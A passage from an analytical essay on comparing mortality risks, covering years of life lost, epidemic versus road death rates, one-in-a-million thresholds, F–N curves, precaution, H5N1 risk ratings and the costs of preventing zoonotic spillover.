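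The Dutch study *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* used the same statistical method for pandemic and seasonal influenza. It estimated 612 deaths and 15,845 years of life lost in the 2009 pandemic, compared with 1,956 deaths and 17,908 years lost in an average season. The pandemic ranked lower on both measures, but the gap was much smaller in years of life lost (88% of the seasonal figure) than in deaths (under a third).

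COVID-19 killed mainly older people, but not only those near the end of their lives. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (Pifarré i Arolas et al., 2021) covered 1.28 million deaths up to early January 2021. The average age at death was 72.9, and each death took an average of 16 years of life. People under 75 accounted for three-quarters of the years lost. In badly hit rich countries, COVID-19 took two to eight times as many years of life as traffic accidents, and a quarter to half as many as heart disease.

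Those 16 years are probably an overestimate, because people who died of COVID-19 were often already ill and had fewer years ahead of them than others their age. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues point out that the same bias affects the figures for influenza and heart disease, so it largely cancels out in those comparisons. It shouldn't cancel out for traffic accidents, which kill many healthy people. Unreported COVID-19 deaths bias the comparison the other way, possibly by more. In 19 countries with weekly death records, using excess deaths instead of reported COVID-19 deaths roughly tripled the estimated years lost, on average.

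The choice of measure matters much less for comparisons of the same disease across countries. Madden ranked 32 countries by excess mortality, age-adjusted excess mortality and years of life lost during the pandemic. The rankings were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.95.

### Whether years of life lost undervalues older people

Some ethicists object to this way of counting. In *Combatting Covid-19*, Harris (2020) argues that "life years are not lives" and that each person should count for one, whatever their age. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old both stand to lose the rest of their lives, and neither knows how long that will be. Harris was criticizing a proposal by Emanuel and colleagues to distribute vaccines in the way that saves the most years of life. They had argued that an early death is worse because it prevents someone from using their skills or reaching their goals, but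 Harris replies that death does this at any age.

Madden argues that the weights are not "ethical" ones and do not make one age group worthier than another, but only measure something different. This is a good defence as long as the figures are just descriptive. If a health ministry ranks hazards by years of life lost and divides its budget accordingly, the weights determine whose deaths it tries hardest to prevent, whatever Madden intended. Ranking hazards by deaths is also an ethical choice, because it treats a death at 95 and a death at 5 as equal losses, which Harris would accept but many people would not.

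The charge of ageism is stronger against measures with an age cut-off. One of the United Nations' development goals aims to reduce deaths from noncommunicable diseases between the ages of 30 and 69. Ebrahim, Ordunez and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the indicator for premature deaths from noncommunicable diseases*, report that critics have called this target ageist. A death at 80 does not count towards it, but counts for 13 years in Madden's example.

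KVCR News' *A New U.N. Health Goal Targets Folks 69 and Under* (2015) quotes both sides of that dispute. The epidemiologist Prabhat Jha replied that developing countries do not have many people over 70, which makes the omission smaller but does not justify it. Peter Lloyd-Sherlock, one of the critics, wanted health officials to reduce the death rate in each age group instead. Death rates by age are also useful for comparing hazards, because readers can see whether the ranking depends on the weight given to each age group and, if it does, apply their own weights.

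### Differences between regions

Madhav and colleagues put the yearly average at 5.0 deaths per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3 in their North Atlantic region. Sub-Saharan Africa's population is much younger, which lowers its rate. If every region had the same mix of ages, the rates would be 7.0 and 1.5, a ratio of almost five to one.

Road death rates also vary between regions. WHO gives 19.4 deaths per 100,000 people for its African Region in 2021, and WHO (2026) gives 6.7 for its European Region, where national rates differ almost twelvefold. For the United States, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives 36,640 deaths, or about 107 micromorts per person.

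| Place | Respiratory epidemics, simulated average (micromorts a year) | Road crashes, recent year (micromorts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 320 | 141 | 2.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 500 | 194 | 2.6 |
| United States | 220 | 107 | 2.1 |
| North Atlantic region (roads: WHO European Region) | 230 | 67 | 3.4 |

The regions in the two columns do not match exactly, especially in the last row, because WHO's European Region extends into Central Asia. Epidemics still rank first in every row. The ranking depends more on whether the simulations are accurate than on the region. The simulated total is about 3.5 times Fan and colleagues' estimate of 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza. If all the regional epidemic figures were too high by that factor, road crashes would lead in the first three rows and roughly tie with epidemics in the fourth.

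COVID-19 did not follow the simulated regional pattern. By the end of 2021, governments in sub-Saharan Africa had reported 1.3 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 17 in the North Atlantic region. WHO's estimates of excess deaths were 11 and 18. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest three explanations:

- **Under-reporting.** African countries missed a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. This accounts for most of the gap in the reported figures, and estimates from antibody surveys raise the African toll further.
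- **Age.** COVID-19 killed mainly older people, and Africa has fewer of them. After allowing for age, the African toll looks much higher. A virus that killed more young adults could produce a different regional pattern.
- **Mortality displacement.** Some people who die in a pandemic would have died soon anyway, so deaths fall below normal afterwards. This presumably matters more in regions with many frail old people, where a count that stops early would overstate the lasting loss.

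The published comparison also overstates the conflict, because it sets the five-to-one ratio, which adjusts for age, against excess deaths, which do not. Without the adjustment, the simulated ratio is 2.2 to one, while the excess deaths give about 0.6 to one. These ratios still contradict each other, but the excess figure for Africa is uncertain because so few African countries had monthly death records. One pandemic with such poor data cannot settle which region has the higher average risk. The age explanation is the most convincing of the three, and it implies that Africa's advantage in 2020 and 2021 depended on the particular virus.

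### Work and contact with animals

Individual exposure changes both the risk from zoonotic epidemics and the risk from other causes of death. More than half of the people who die on the roads are not in a car, and nearly a third are motorcyclists, according to WHO. Wearing a helmet makes a motorcyclist more than six times less likely to die in a crash. The global average of 141 micromorts for road deaths is therefore a poor guide for someone who rides a motorcycle to work, or for someone who rarely leaves home.

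How far a poultry worker's risk exceeds the national average depends largely on whether the virus can spread between people. Suppose a bird influenza virus that cannot spread this way kills 10 people a year in a country of 50 million, all of them among the country's 100,000 poultry workers. The national average risk is 0.2 micromorts a year, which is tiny compared with the risk from road crashes. Each poultry worker's risk is 100 micromorts a year, not far below the global average for road crashes.

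If the virus then starts to spread between people, most of its victims will never have handled poultry, so poultry workers share this pandemic risk with everyone else. Based on the simulated average, a poultry worker's total risk would be about 420 micromorts a year and an office worker's 320. The job would therefore matter less than being 85 instead of 35.

Occupation can reverse a ranking, as it may for health workers exposed to Ebola. The simulated average for haemorrhagic fevers in sub-Saharan Africa is 17 micromorts a year, less than a tenth of the road risk there. But Uekermann and colleagues estimated that health workers' risk of catching Ebola in the West African epidemic was about 100 times the ordinary risk. If the same ratio applied to deaths in the simulated epidemics, a health worker's average would be about 1,700 micromorts a year, nearly nine times the road risk. This figure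 is rough because the ratio comes from one epidemic and protective equipment can change it greatly.

Individual risk differs most from the average when a person knows they have been exposed. The Global Burden of Disease study's estimate of 15,800 rabies deaths in 2023 comes to about 2 micromorts per person worldwide. That average does not apply to a child just bitten by a rabid dog. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, but prompt treatment, including vaccination, nearly always prevents it. If, for illustration, an untreated bite had a 10% chance of causing rabies, the child's risk of death without treatment would be about 100,000 micromorts, equal to about 700 years of average road risk.

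## When a risk can be called negligible

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which regulators treat a risk as too small to act on, because acting would take more effort than it could be worth. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The most familiar threshold is a chance of one in a million.

### One in a million

The figure grew out of American food law. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer, whatever the dose. In 1962 it allowed cancer-causing animal drugs, such as the growth hormone DES, if inspectors found no residue in the meat. Rodricks (2019), who worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that as laboratory tests improved, chemists could find traces in meat that earlier tests would have missed. The agency therefore needed a level of risk that it could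 treat as zero.

Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute, suggested one in 100 million as the threshold for a negligible risk. Another Unique Perspective's *One-in-a-Million Risk* (2008) quotes a magazine article that traces the suggestion to Thanksgiving 1959, when the health secretary advised Americans not to serve cranberries because of possible pesticide residues. Mantel later said of the figure, "we just pulled it out of a hat". The FDA relaxed it to one in a million in the 1970s. For *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), Kelly telephoned federal officials who used the one-in-a-million figure and found none who could document its origin.

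A threshold can be useful even if its origin is arbitrary. Speed limits are round numbers too, and an agency with a thousand chemicals to review needs some way to set most of them aside. Having no threshold can lead to absurd results. The FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, one of which it estimated to carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned the approval of both because the law allowed no exception for trivial cancer risks.

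Around 1990, Congress considered a law that, according to Ochert (2000) in *It's a question of balance*, would have shut any factory that added a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The risk analyst John Graham pointed out that a newborn baby's risk of being killed by a falling aeroplane is four times as high.

### Whose risk, over what period, and how finely divided

A threshold of "one in a million" means little unless we know whose risk it covers. If everyone on Earth ran a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, about 8,200 people would die each year. If only the 1,000 neighbours of a waste site ran that risk, one of them would die every thousand years on average.

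A risk can also be negligible on average but high for some people. In the earlier example of a bird influenza that kills 10 poultry workers a year, the average risk across the country is 0.2 micromorts, which is below the line, but each worker's risk is 100 micromorts.

Agencies often tolerate more risk for people whose exposure brings some benefit. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts lifetime cancer risks from one in a million to one in 10,000. The US Army's reference document RD-230 uses the upper limit, one in 10,000, for chemicals that soldiers are exposed to on a one-year deployment, and describes this choice as a policy decision.

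The period over which a risk is counted matters just as much. American cancer rules usually count risk over a lifetime, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls a risk of death "broadly acceptable" at about one in a million a year, which is about 70 in a million over a 70-year life. Almost any risk can be called negligible if the period is short enough. The world's average risk of dying on the road is 141 in a million a year but only 0.39 in a million a day, and the risk from respiratory epidemics would count as negligible in most single years.

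Dividing a hazard into smaller ones has the same effect. Suppose 200 models of car were each involved in an equal share of road deaths. Each model's share would be about 0.7 micromorts a year, so a regulator who applied the threshold to one model at a time would dismiss every model, although together they were involved in more than a million deaths a year. Someone could dismiss the risk of epidemics in the same way by assessing each virus separately. Even a person who is certain to die this year has, on average, only a one-in-31-million chance of dying in any particular second.

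In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson use reasons of this kind to argue that such thresholds have no place in a theory of rational choice. Despite this objection, a regulator can still use a threshold as a practical rule, provided it is applied to the combined risk from everything that one decision would affect. A decision about whether to monitor animal viruses affects the risk from all of them, so the relevant figure is their total risk.

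The available estimates put that total far above the threshold of one in a million a year. Madhav and colleagues' simulated average is 320 micromorts a year, and even Fan and colleagues' lower estimate of 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza comes to about 88. The risk would be below the threshold only if the simulated average were more than 300 times too high.

### Stricter limits for accidents that kill many

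A threshold for individual risk does not distinguish between a plant that kills one neighbour a year and a plant that kills a hundred neighbours once a century. Some safety regulators therefore also use the exceedance curve, which they call a frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve.

Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* describes how analysts prepare the data for a chemical plant. They list every combination of hole size, type of release, wind speed and wind direction, and treat each as a separate accident with its own probability and consequences. To draw the plant's curve, they add up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least *N* people, for each number of deaths *N*. The regulator then compares this curve with a limit line.

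The slope of the line expresses an attitude to large accidents. A neutral line allows an accident ten times as deadly if it is ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants requires it to be a hundred times as rare:

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline, maximum yearly frequency | Neutral line from the same starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
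| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line is 100 times as strict as the neutral line, as if each death in the larger accident counted 100 times as much as a death in the smaller one.

People have long disagreed about whether a small chance of many deaths should count for more than a certainty of fewer deaths when the expected number is the same. For example, 100 people on an island might have to choose between the certain death of one of them, picked at random, and a 1% chance that all of them die. Under either option, the expected number of deaths is one and each person has a 1% risk of dying. Some people would give up a good deal to avoid the second option because it could end the community. Others would prefer it because everyone would probably live.

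The usual argument for stricter limits is that large accidents do additional harm by overwhelming hospitals, destroying families and shaking trust in institutions. Opponents reply that a victim loses just as much whether or not others die on the same day, so extra spending on large accidents leaves more people to die in small ones. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked members of the public about safety on the London Underground and found little support for paying more per life to prevent large accidents.

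Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) doubted that any formula based only on the number of deaths could work. They argued that an accident matters partly for what it reveals about future danger, so a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can do more social damage than a large train crash. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) objected to the limit lines because a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at one point, while a plant that is more dangerous overall can pass by staying just below the line everywhere.

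For epidemics, it seems better to estimate the additional harm of a large outbreak than to multiply deaths by a penalty for size. If full hospitals would add 20% to a pandemic's death toll, the estimate should include those deaths, along with any economic losses. A penalty for size would then count these harms twice. This approach leaves out outcomes so extreme that a society would not recover, for which an adjusted death count is a poor measure.

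Risk limits for industrial plants do not transfer directly to a worldwide hazard, but their slopes, which set how much rarer a deadlier event must be, allow a rough comparison. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, a year with at least 68 million deaths is only about four times as rare as one with at least 10 million. A neutral slope, where frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, would require it to be nearly seven times as rare, and the Dutch slope about 46 times.

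### The case for everyday comparisons

People who compare frightening hazards with the risks of bathtubs and cars are often responding to a real mistake. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome provokes strong feelings, people attend to how bad it is and hardly notice how likely it is. In one experiment that supports this, the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median amounts were $1 and $18, which track the probability much better.

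Fear of a rare hazard can also push people towards a more dangerous alternative. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared American road deaths after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the pattern of earlier years. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he estimated that about 1,600 more people than expected died on the roads in the following 12 months, as travellers drove instead of flying. That is about six times the number of people on the four hijacked planes.

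Some of these deaths may not have been caused by people avoiding planes. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that the rise in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and suggested stress and impaired driving as causes. Comparing the risks of driving and flying is still useful, because people choosing between them need to know which is safer. Road deaths rarely bear on decisions about epidemics in the same way, because people don't have to choose between the two risks.

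In *Hardly Existential* (2010), John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimated an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million, based on data from 1970 to 2007. The risk was one in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub and one in 8,200 for dying in a traffic accident. They noted that regulators generally accept risks below one in a million a year, and concluded that terrorism hardly justified the money governments were spending to counter it.

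Their argument is better than the usual one because it uses 38 years of data, including the worst attack on record, and states a threshold. The result still depends on the period chosen. Most of the deaths occurred on one day, so a record that began in 2002 would have given a far lower risk. For 2001 alone, the risk would have been about one in 95,000, well above the threshold.

The economist David Henderson and Charley Hooper defended similar comparisons during the COVID-19 pandemic. A correspondent, Ross Levatter, objected that people reasonably fear sudden, painful or unfair deaths more than deaths that are more probable. In their reply on Econlib, an economics website, they largely agreed, but said they were really asking which deaths are worth trying to prevent. They included deaths from heart disease and COVID-19, but not from sharks. This is a more defensible use of everyday comparisons,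 and it doesn't require anyone to call the smaller risk negligible.

### The bathtub fallacy

An article on UnHerd, a British website, uses the term "Bathtub Fallacy" for the argument that a risk should not worry us because more people drown in the bath. According to the article, the argument fails because the risk being dismissed may escalate, whereas falls from ladders will never become an epidemic.

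UnHerd groups terrorism with infectious disease as a risk that can escalate, unlike drowning in a bathtub. Mueller and Stewart could agree about bathtubs but would dispute the claim about terrorism. Some contagious diseases have grown from a handful of cases to millions of deaths, so they clearly can escalate. The evidence for terrorism is less clear, and calling its comparison with bathtub deaths a fallacy does not show that it can escalate.

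Another of Henderson's correspondents gave the example of Pearl Harbor. In December 1941, Japanese attacks had killed far fewer Americans than car crashes had, yet it would have been foolish to worry more about cars. Henderson conceded that the comparison has to include the chance of further attacks and of defeat, because "it makes sense to look at the whole thing, not just a piece". For an outbreak, this means also counting the deaths it may still cause.

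In 2014, when people were pointing out that vending machines had killed more Americans than Ebola had, the radiologist Saurabh Jha made two objections on KevinMD, a medical website. The first was that risk depends on exposure. Vending machines may kill more people than crocodiles do, but that is no reason to swim in a crocodile-infested river. The second was that overreacting to Ebola would be embarrassing and costly but underreacting could be catastrophic, so it is sensible to ask which mistake would be worse.

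Jha likened this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. The comparison is apt and shows the reasoning's weakness. If the size of the worst error decides everything, a sufficiently terrible possibility outweighs all others, however unlikely it is. Jha could not use the rule to decide whether to ban flights from West Africa, because a ban might also keep medical staff from reaching the epidemic.

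### Precaution and its limits

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and three co-authors developed this reasoning into a formal rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Their argument starts from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. If an activity has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin is 63% over 1,000 repetitions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and more than 99% over 5,000. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis weighs losses against gains, but after ruin there are no later gains to offset the loss. They conclude that when ruin is possible, the burden of proof should fall on whoever says the activity is safe.

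The standard objection to unlimited precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a new drug may harm people, but so may keeping it off the market, so a rule against taking any risk forbids both. In West Africa, for example, some patients who avoided clinics for fear of Ebola died of malaria. Kaplan and Garrick open their paper on risk by saying that people cannot avoid risk in life and can only choose between risks.

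Taleb and his colleagues accept part of this. Their 2014 paper restricts the principle to harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning it can spread through a whole society or ecosystem. It leaves local harms, including road crashes and even accidents at individual nuclear plants, to ordinary risk management. In their exchange with Ioannidis, they also acknowledge that there are "frivolous risk claims" and demand "evidence of no harm" only for systemic risks that multiply.

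The restriction is a reply to the objection that the principle would keep everyone at home. It is less useful for deciding how to respond to outbreaks, because almost any new virus might turn out to spread. MERS-like viruses alone cause at least 60 spillovers a year in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, and nobody could respond to each as a threat to civilisation. A drastic response may also cause systemic harm. Critics also dispute which activities the principle should cover. The 2014 paper included genetically modified crops, although major scientific bodies have found the approved ones no riskier to eat than conventional food.

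The principle best supports cheap measures taken early. Taleb and colleagues themselves advise stopping such a risk while it is still cheap to stop. Isolating the first few patients costs little even if the virus would have died out anyway, so a small chance of preventing an epidemic is enough to justify it. Closing a country's schools for a year requires much stronger evidence.

### How people receive risk comparisons

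Paul Slovic's research suggests that people who reject a comparison with an everyday risk have often understood the numbers. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that experts ranked hazards largely by yearly deaths, while other people also considered dread, unfamiliarity and the potential for catastrophe. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th.

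In the same line of research, people without expert training estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than almost anything else on the list, but they expected an enormous number in a disastrous year. They already believed that cars kill more people, so telling them this would have added nothing. They may have been wrong about nuclear accidents, but considering disastrous years as well as average ones suits epidemics fairly well.

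Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic turned such findings into advice in a 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants. It sorted comparisons into five ranks by how well the public was likely to accept them:

- **Best received:** comparing the same risk at two different times, comparing it with a standard, or comparing different estimates of it.
- **In between:** comparing the risk with the alternatives, with the same risk elsewhere, or with other causes of the same disease.
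- **Worst received:** comparing it with unrelated risks such as smoking, driving or lightning.

Plant managers have been warned that comparing their plant's risk with a risk such as driving could badly damage their credibility. Neighbours are likely to hear "your drive to work is more dangerous than our plant" as a claim that they have no right to complain, although they chose to drive and did not choose the plant.

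The ranking was based more on experience than on experiments. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1990) tested it by asking people to judge 14 comparisons from the manual, written for an imaginary plant, and found no clear relation between the judgements and the predicted order. Slovic, Nancy Kraus and Covello replied that context matters a great deal. That is plausible, since a reader in a study has less reason to be angry than someone who lives beside a leaking tank, but if context matters that much, a fixed ranking is less useful.

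The evidence does not show that unrelated comparisons always offend people. The better reason to avoid saying "more people drown in the bath" during an outbreak is that people are asking about the risk next month, and the comparison uses last year's deaths.

### What "low risk" means for H5N1

H5N1 avian influenza, a current test of these ideas, has spread widely in wild birds and poultry, and since 2024 in American dairy cattle. On 23 November 2026, CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reported 75 human infections with H5 viruses in the United States since 2024, with three deaths. Oregon reported another case two days later, so the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) gives a total of 76 in an assessment reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of those 76 people, 46 had contact with dairy cattle, 24 with poultry operations and three with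 other animals, while three had no known contact. Investigators have found no spread between people in the United States.

All the main agencies call the risk to the public low, but they differ about people who work with animals:

| Agency | General public | People exposed to infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Low | Moderate to high |
| WHO | Low | Low to moderate |
| ECDC (for Europe) | Low | Low to moderate |

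The WHO ratings come from WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), which followed the first known death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings.

The meaning of a "low" risk depends on how the risk was assessed. In CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), experts rated the likelihood that members of the public would catch the virus as very low and the impact as moderate, and combined the two into a low risk. That rating applies to one date and to a virus that does not spread between people. The assessment separately states that the virus could cause a pandemic if it gained the ability to spread that way.

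CDC uses its *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (IRAT) to assess the emergence and impact of animal influenza viruses. Emergence is the risk that a virus will become able to spread steadily between people. Impact is how much harm it could do if it did.

1. Influenza experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, such as human infections so far, spread between laboratory animals, existing immunity and severity of disease.
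2. Each element gets one weight for emergence and another for impact. Human infections rank first for emergence, while severity ranks ninth for emergence and first for impact.
3. The weighted scores add up to two totals. A total below 4 is low, 4 to 7.9 is moderate, and 8 or more is high.

Suppose severity had a weight of 0.3 for impact and 0.02 for emergence. If new evidence raised a virus's severity score by three points, its impact total would rise by 0.9 and its emergence total by 0.06. If the two totals were combined, a deadly virus that cannot spread could score the same as a mild virus that might soon spread.

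CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025) gives the most recent scores for H5N1. A virus of the type found in dairy cattle scored 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and one of a type more common in wild birds scored 5.21 and 6.00. All four scores are moderate. They are consistent with CDC's rating of H5N1 as a low risk now because they assess future risk.

These scores are more useful for ranking viruses than for estimating the chance of a pandemic. A score of 5.59 does not mean a 56% chance, and the CDC says that the tool cannot predict a pandemic. According to *CDC Scales Back Updates On H5N1 Bird Flu*, four swine influenza viruses rank above H5N1 for emergence, though they get much less attention. The labels also vary between methods. In *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)*, Jones and Beitelshees (2026) scored H5N1 at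 3.28 out of 5 with another system and called that moderate to high.

Judged by past deaths, H5N1 looks like a trivial risk. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) lists 997 cases and 478 deaths worldwide from 2003 to March 2026. That is about 21 deaths a year, compared with the 113 that Kopytoff gave for ladder accidents in American workplaces alone. Nearly half of the confirmed patients died, but the true fatality rate is probably lower because mild cases often go unnoticed. The CDC reports that 7% of dairy workers in one survey in Michigan and Colorado had antibodies showing they had been infected.

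The risk of a pandemic has to be judged separately. A one-in-2,200 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 18.0 million people, about as many as COVID-19 had killed by 2023, would add one micromort to the world's average yearly risk of death. Calling the pandemic risk from H5N1 negligible would require good reason to think that the chance of such a pandemic is lower than that.

The history of H5N1 is not enough to show that its pandemic risk is negligible. The virus has infected people since 1997 without causing a pandemic. If the chance of a pandemic were 10% a year, the probability of going 29 years without one would be about 5%, so the chance is unlikely to be that high. But at 1% a year the probability would be about 75%, so we can't tell from this record whether the annual chance is 1% or one in 2,200.

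FAO/WHO/WOAH (2026), a joint assessment by the UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health, concludes that current H5 viruses would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people. Most experiments with ferrets have found no efficient spread through the air, although CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* describes one in which a virus from a Michigan dairy worker did spread that way. But people have very little immunity to the main surface protein of H5 viruses, and according to the assessment, its rating "may change rapidly".

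The number of human bird flu cases can change quickly. The United States had 70 cases by the end of February 2025 and only one more in the following 19 months. *PAHO Reports Decline in Americas Avian Flu* (PoultryMed, 2026) reported no human cases in the Americas in 2026 up to mid-August. Five Americans then tested positive in October and November, as seasonal influenza was returning. Experts quoted in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) worry that the two viruses could exchange genes in someone who catches both.

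The CDC lists developments that would change its rating, including spread between people outside a household, more cases without a link to animals, and sustained spread among pigs. Another day without deaths is not among them. A list like this is more useful to the public than the word "low" because it shows which news should worry people.

### When the conclusion follows

A comparison with an everyday hazard does support the word "negligible" when all of these conditions hold:

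- The figure for the hazard is an estimate of future deaths that includes unlikely large outcomes, and even the higher credible estimates are below the threshold.
- The threshold applies to the whole hazard, over a stated period, and to the people most exposed as well as to the average person.
- There is a good reason to ignore the everyday hazard, beyond the fact that people are used to it.
- One case cannot set off many others, or strong evidence (such as dozens of failed spillovers) shows that chains of infection die out.
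- The toll would stay low without the current control measures, or those measures will continue.

For an American who has no contact with farm animals or wild birds, the risk of catching H5N1 from an animal meets these conditions. Three deaths in 32 months come to about 0.003 micromorts a year per resident, which overstates the risk to someone who never goes near an infected animal. Even if the true figure were 300 times higher, the risk would be about one in a million a year. The average is not a reliable guide to the risk for someone who works in a milking parlour. The risk that H5N1 will start a pandemic does not meet the first and fourth conditions for anyone, whether or not they have contact with animals.

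## Ranking risks by what action would achieve

Spending more to reduce a large risk can still be a poor use of money. Suppose hazard A kills 1 million people every year, and spending another $1 billion a year would save 1,000 of them. Hazard B kills 100,000 people a year on average, and the same sum would cut its risk by 5%, saving an average of 5,000 people a year.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
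| Expected annual deaths | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share averted by another $1 billion a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Deaths averted a year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per death averted | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

A ranks first by burden and B ranks first by benefit. The death toll still matters, because

deaths averted = expected annual deaths × share of them that the money averts

The share of deaths that a given amount of spending would prevent can differ between hazards by much more than the death toll does. It also tends to shrink as spending grows, since governments usually buy the cheapest measures first. Even if the first billion spent on hazard A saved 100,000 people, the next billion may save far fewer.

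If B is a rare epidemic, the 5,000 deaths prevented each year is also an average. For example, if B has a 1% chance each year of killing 10 million people, cutting the risk by 5% lowers that chance to 0.95%, which prevents one epidemic every 2,000 years on average. The programme could be well worth the money even if nobody could ever identify an epidemic it prevented.

### The cost of preventing spillover

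Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) argue in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* that governments put too much effort into outbreaks that have already begun and too little into stopping viruses from reaching people. They listed 29 new viral zoonoses since 1918 that had each killed at least 10 people, scaled the death tolls to the present population and fitted a curve to them.

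| Scenario | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.3 million |
| Extreme outbreaks 10% less likely | 3.0 million |
| All outbreaks half as frequent | 1.7 million |
| Baseline without the 1918 influenza | 0.4 million |

The cuts of 10% and one half are assumptions about what prevention might achieve. The measures and their yearly costs are:

- closing China's wildlife farms, $19 billion
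- halving deforestation in the places where new diseases tend to emerge, $1.5 to $9.6 billion
- reducing spillover from livestock, about $0.5 to $0.85 billion
- monitoring the wildlife trade, $250 to $750 million
- detecting and controlling early outbreaks in 31 high-risk countries, $217 to $279 million
- cataloguing unknown animal viruses, $120 to $340 million

Bernstein and colleagues put the total at about $20 billion a year, although these items add up to between $21.6 and $30.8 billion. They value each life at between $107,000 and $6.4 million, depending on the country's wealth, which puts the expected loss of life at $350 billion to $21 trillion a year. The programme would cost roughly a twentieth of the lower figure, so at the lowest value of a life it would have to avert more than about a twentieth of the expected deaths to be worth its cost. If lives are valued more highly, averting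 a smaller share would be enough.

They also write that "even a 1% reduction" in risk would be cost-effective. One per cent of 3.3 million deaths is 33,000, worth $3.5 billion at the lowest value of a life. Adding 1% of their estimated $212 billion in yearly economic losses brings the benefit to $5.7 billion, well short of the $20 billion cost. The claim is true if the average life is worth more than about $540,000. *Global health 2050* uses a common rule that values a life at 160 times average income, or about $1.8 million worldwide. The claim is therefore probably right on average, though not if most of the deaths are in poor countries.

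Nobody knows whether the programme would cut the risk by 1%, 10% or 50%. The size of the reduction matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they would like more certainty about it.

*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* disputes the 3.3 million estimate, arguing that the 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics, raises the average almost tenfold, and that HIV is not usually considered an acute outbreak. It also objects that advocates have used the figure to justify spending about $20 billion a year. The point about antibiotics is fair, but leaving out 1918 assumes that nothing like it can happen again. It is better to keep both 1918 and HIV and treat 3.3 million as a high estimate. Madhav and colleagues, who left out HIV, estimated 2.5 million, and Fan and colleagues estimated 720,000 for influenza alone.

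### The Lancet Commission on preparedness

In *Global health 2050*, the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, a group of economists and health researchers, warns that the estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year should only "broadly position our thinking". It also cites a WHO and World Bank estimate that a proper system for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response would cost $31.1 billion a year, of which at least $10.5 billion would have to be new international money.

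Valued at 160 times income each, the expected deaths amount to 5.1% of world income, or about $4.4 trillion a year if world income is $87 trillion. The extra $10.5 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about a quarter of 1%. A great many health programmes pass this very easy test. Passing it means the money would not be wasted, but a government choosing between programmes needs to know which would do more.

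The commission makes a stronger claim for vaccines against pandemic viruses, where it expects spending of a few billion dollars a year to return ten times the investment or more. Any such estimate depends on how often pandemics occur and how much sooner a vaccine would arrive. The commission also warns that most deaths in the next pandemic could occur within the first three to six months, perhaps too early for even a vaccine developed in 100 days to prevent them, and that an effective vaccine may never arrive.

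Its evidence on the response to COVID-19 is closer to a measurement. From January 2020 to early May 2023, excess deaths were 3.8% of expected deaths in Japan, 13% worldwide and 26% in Russia. At Japan's rate, the world would have had about 7.6 million excess deaths instead of 26 million. The commission attributes much of the most successful countries' performance to acting early, isolating the infected, quarantining their contacts and supporting both groups financially. That is plausible, but Japan and Russia differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how many excess deaths a given budget could prevent in other countries.

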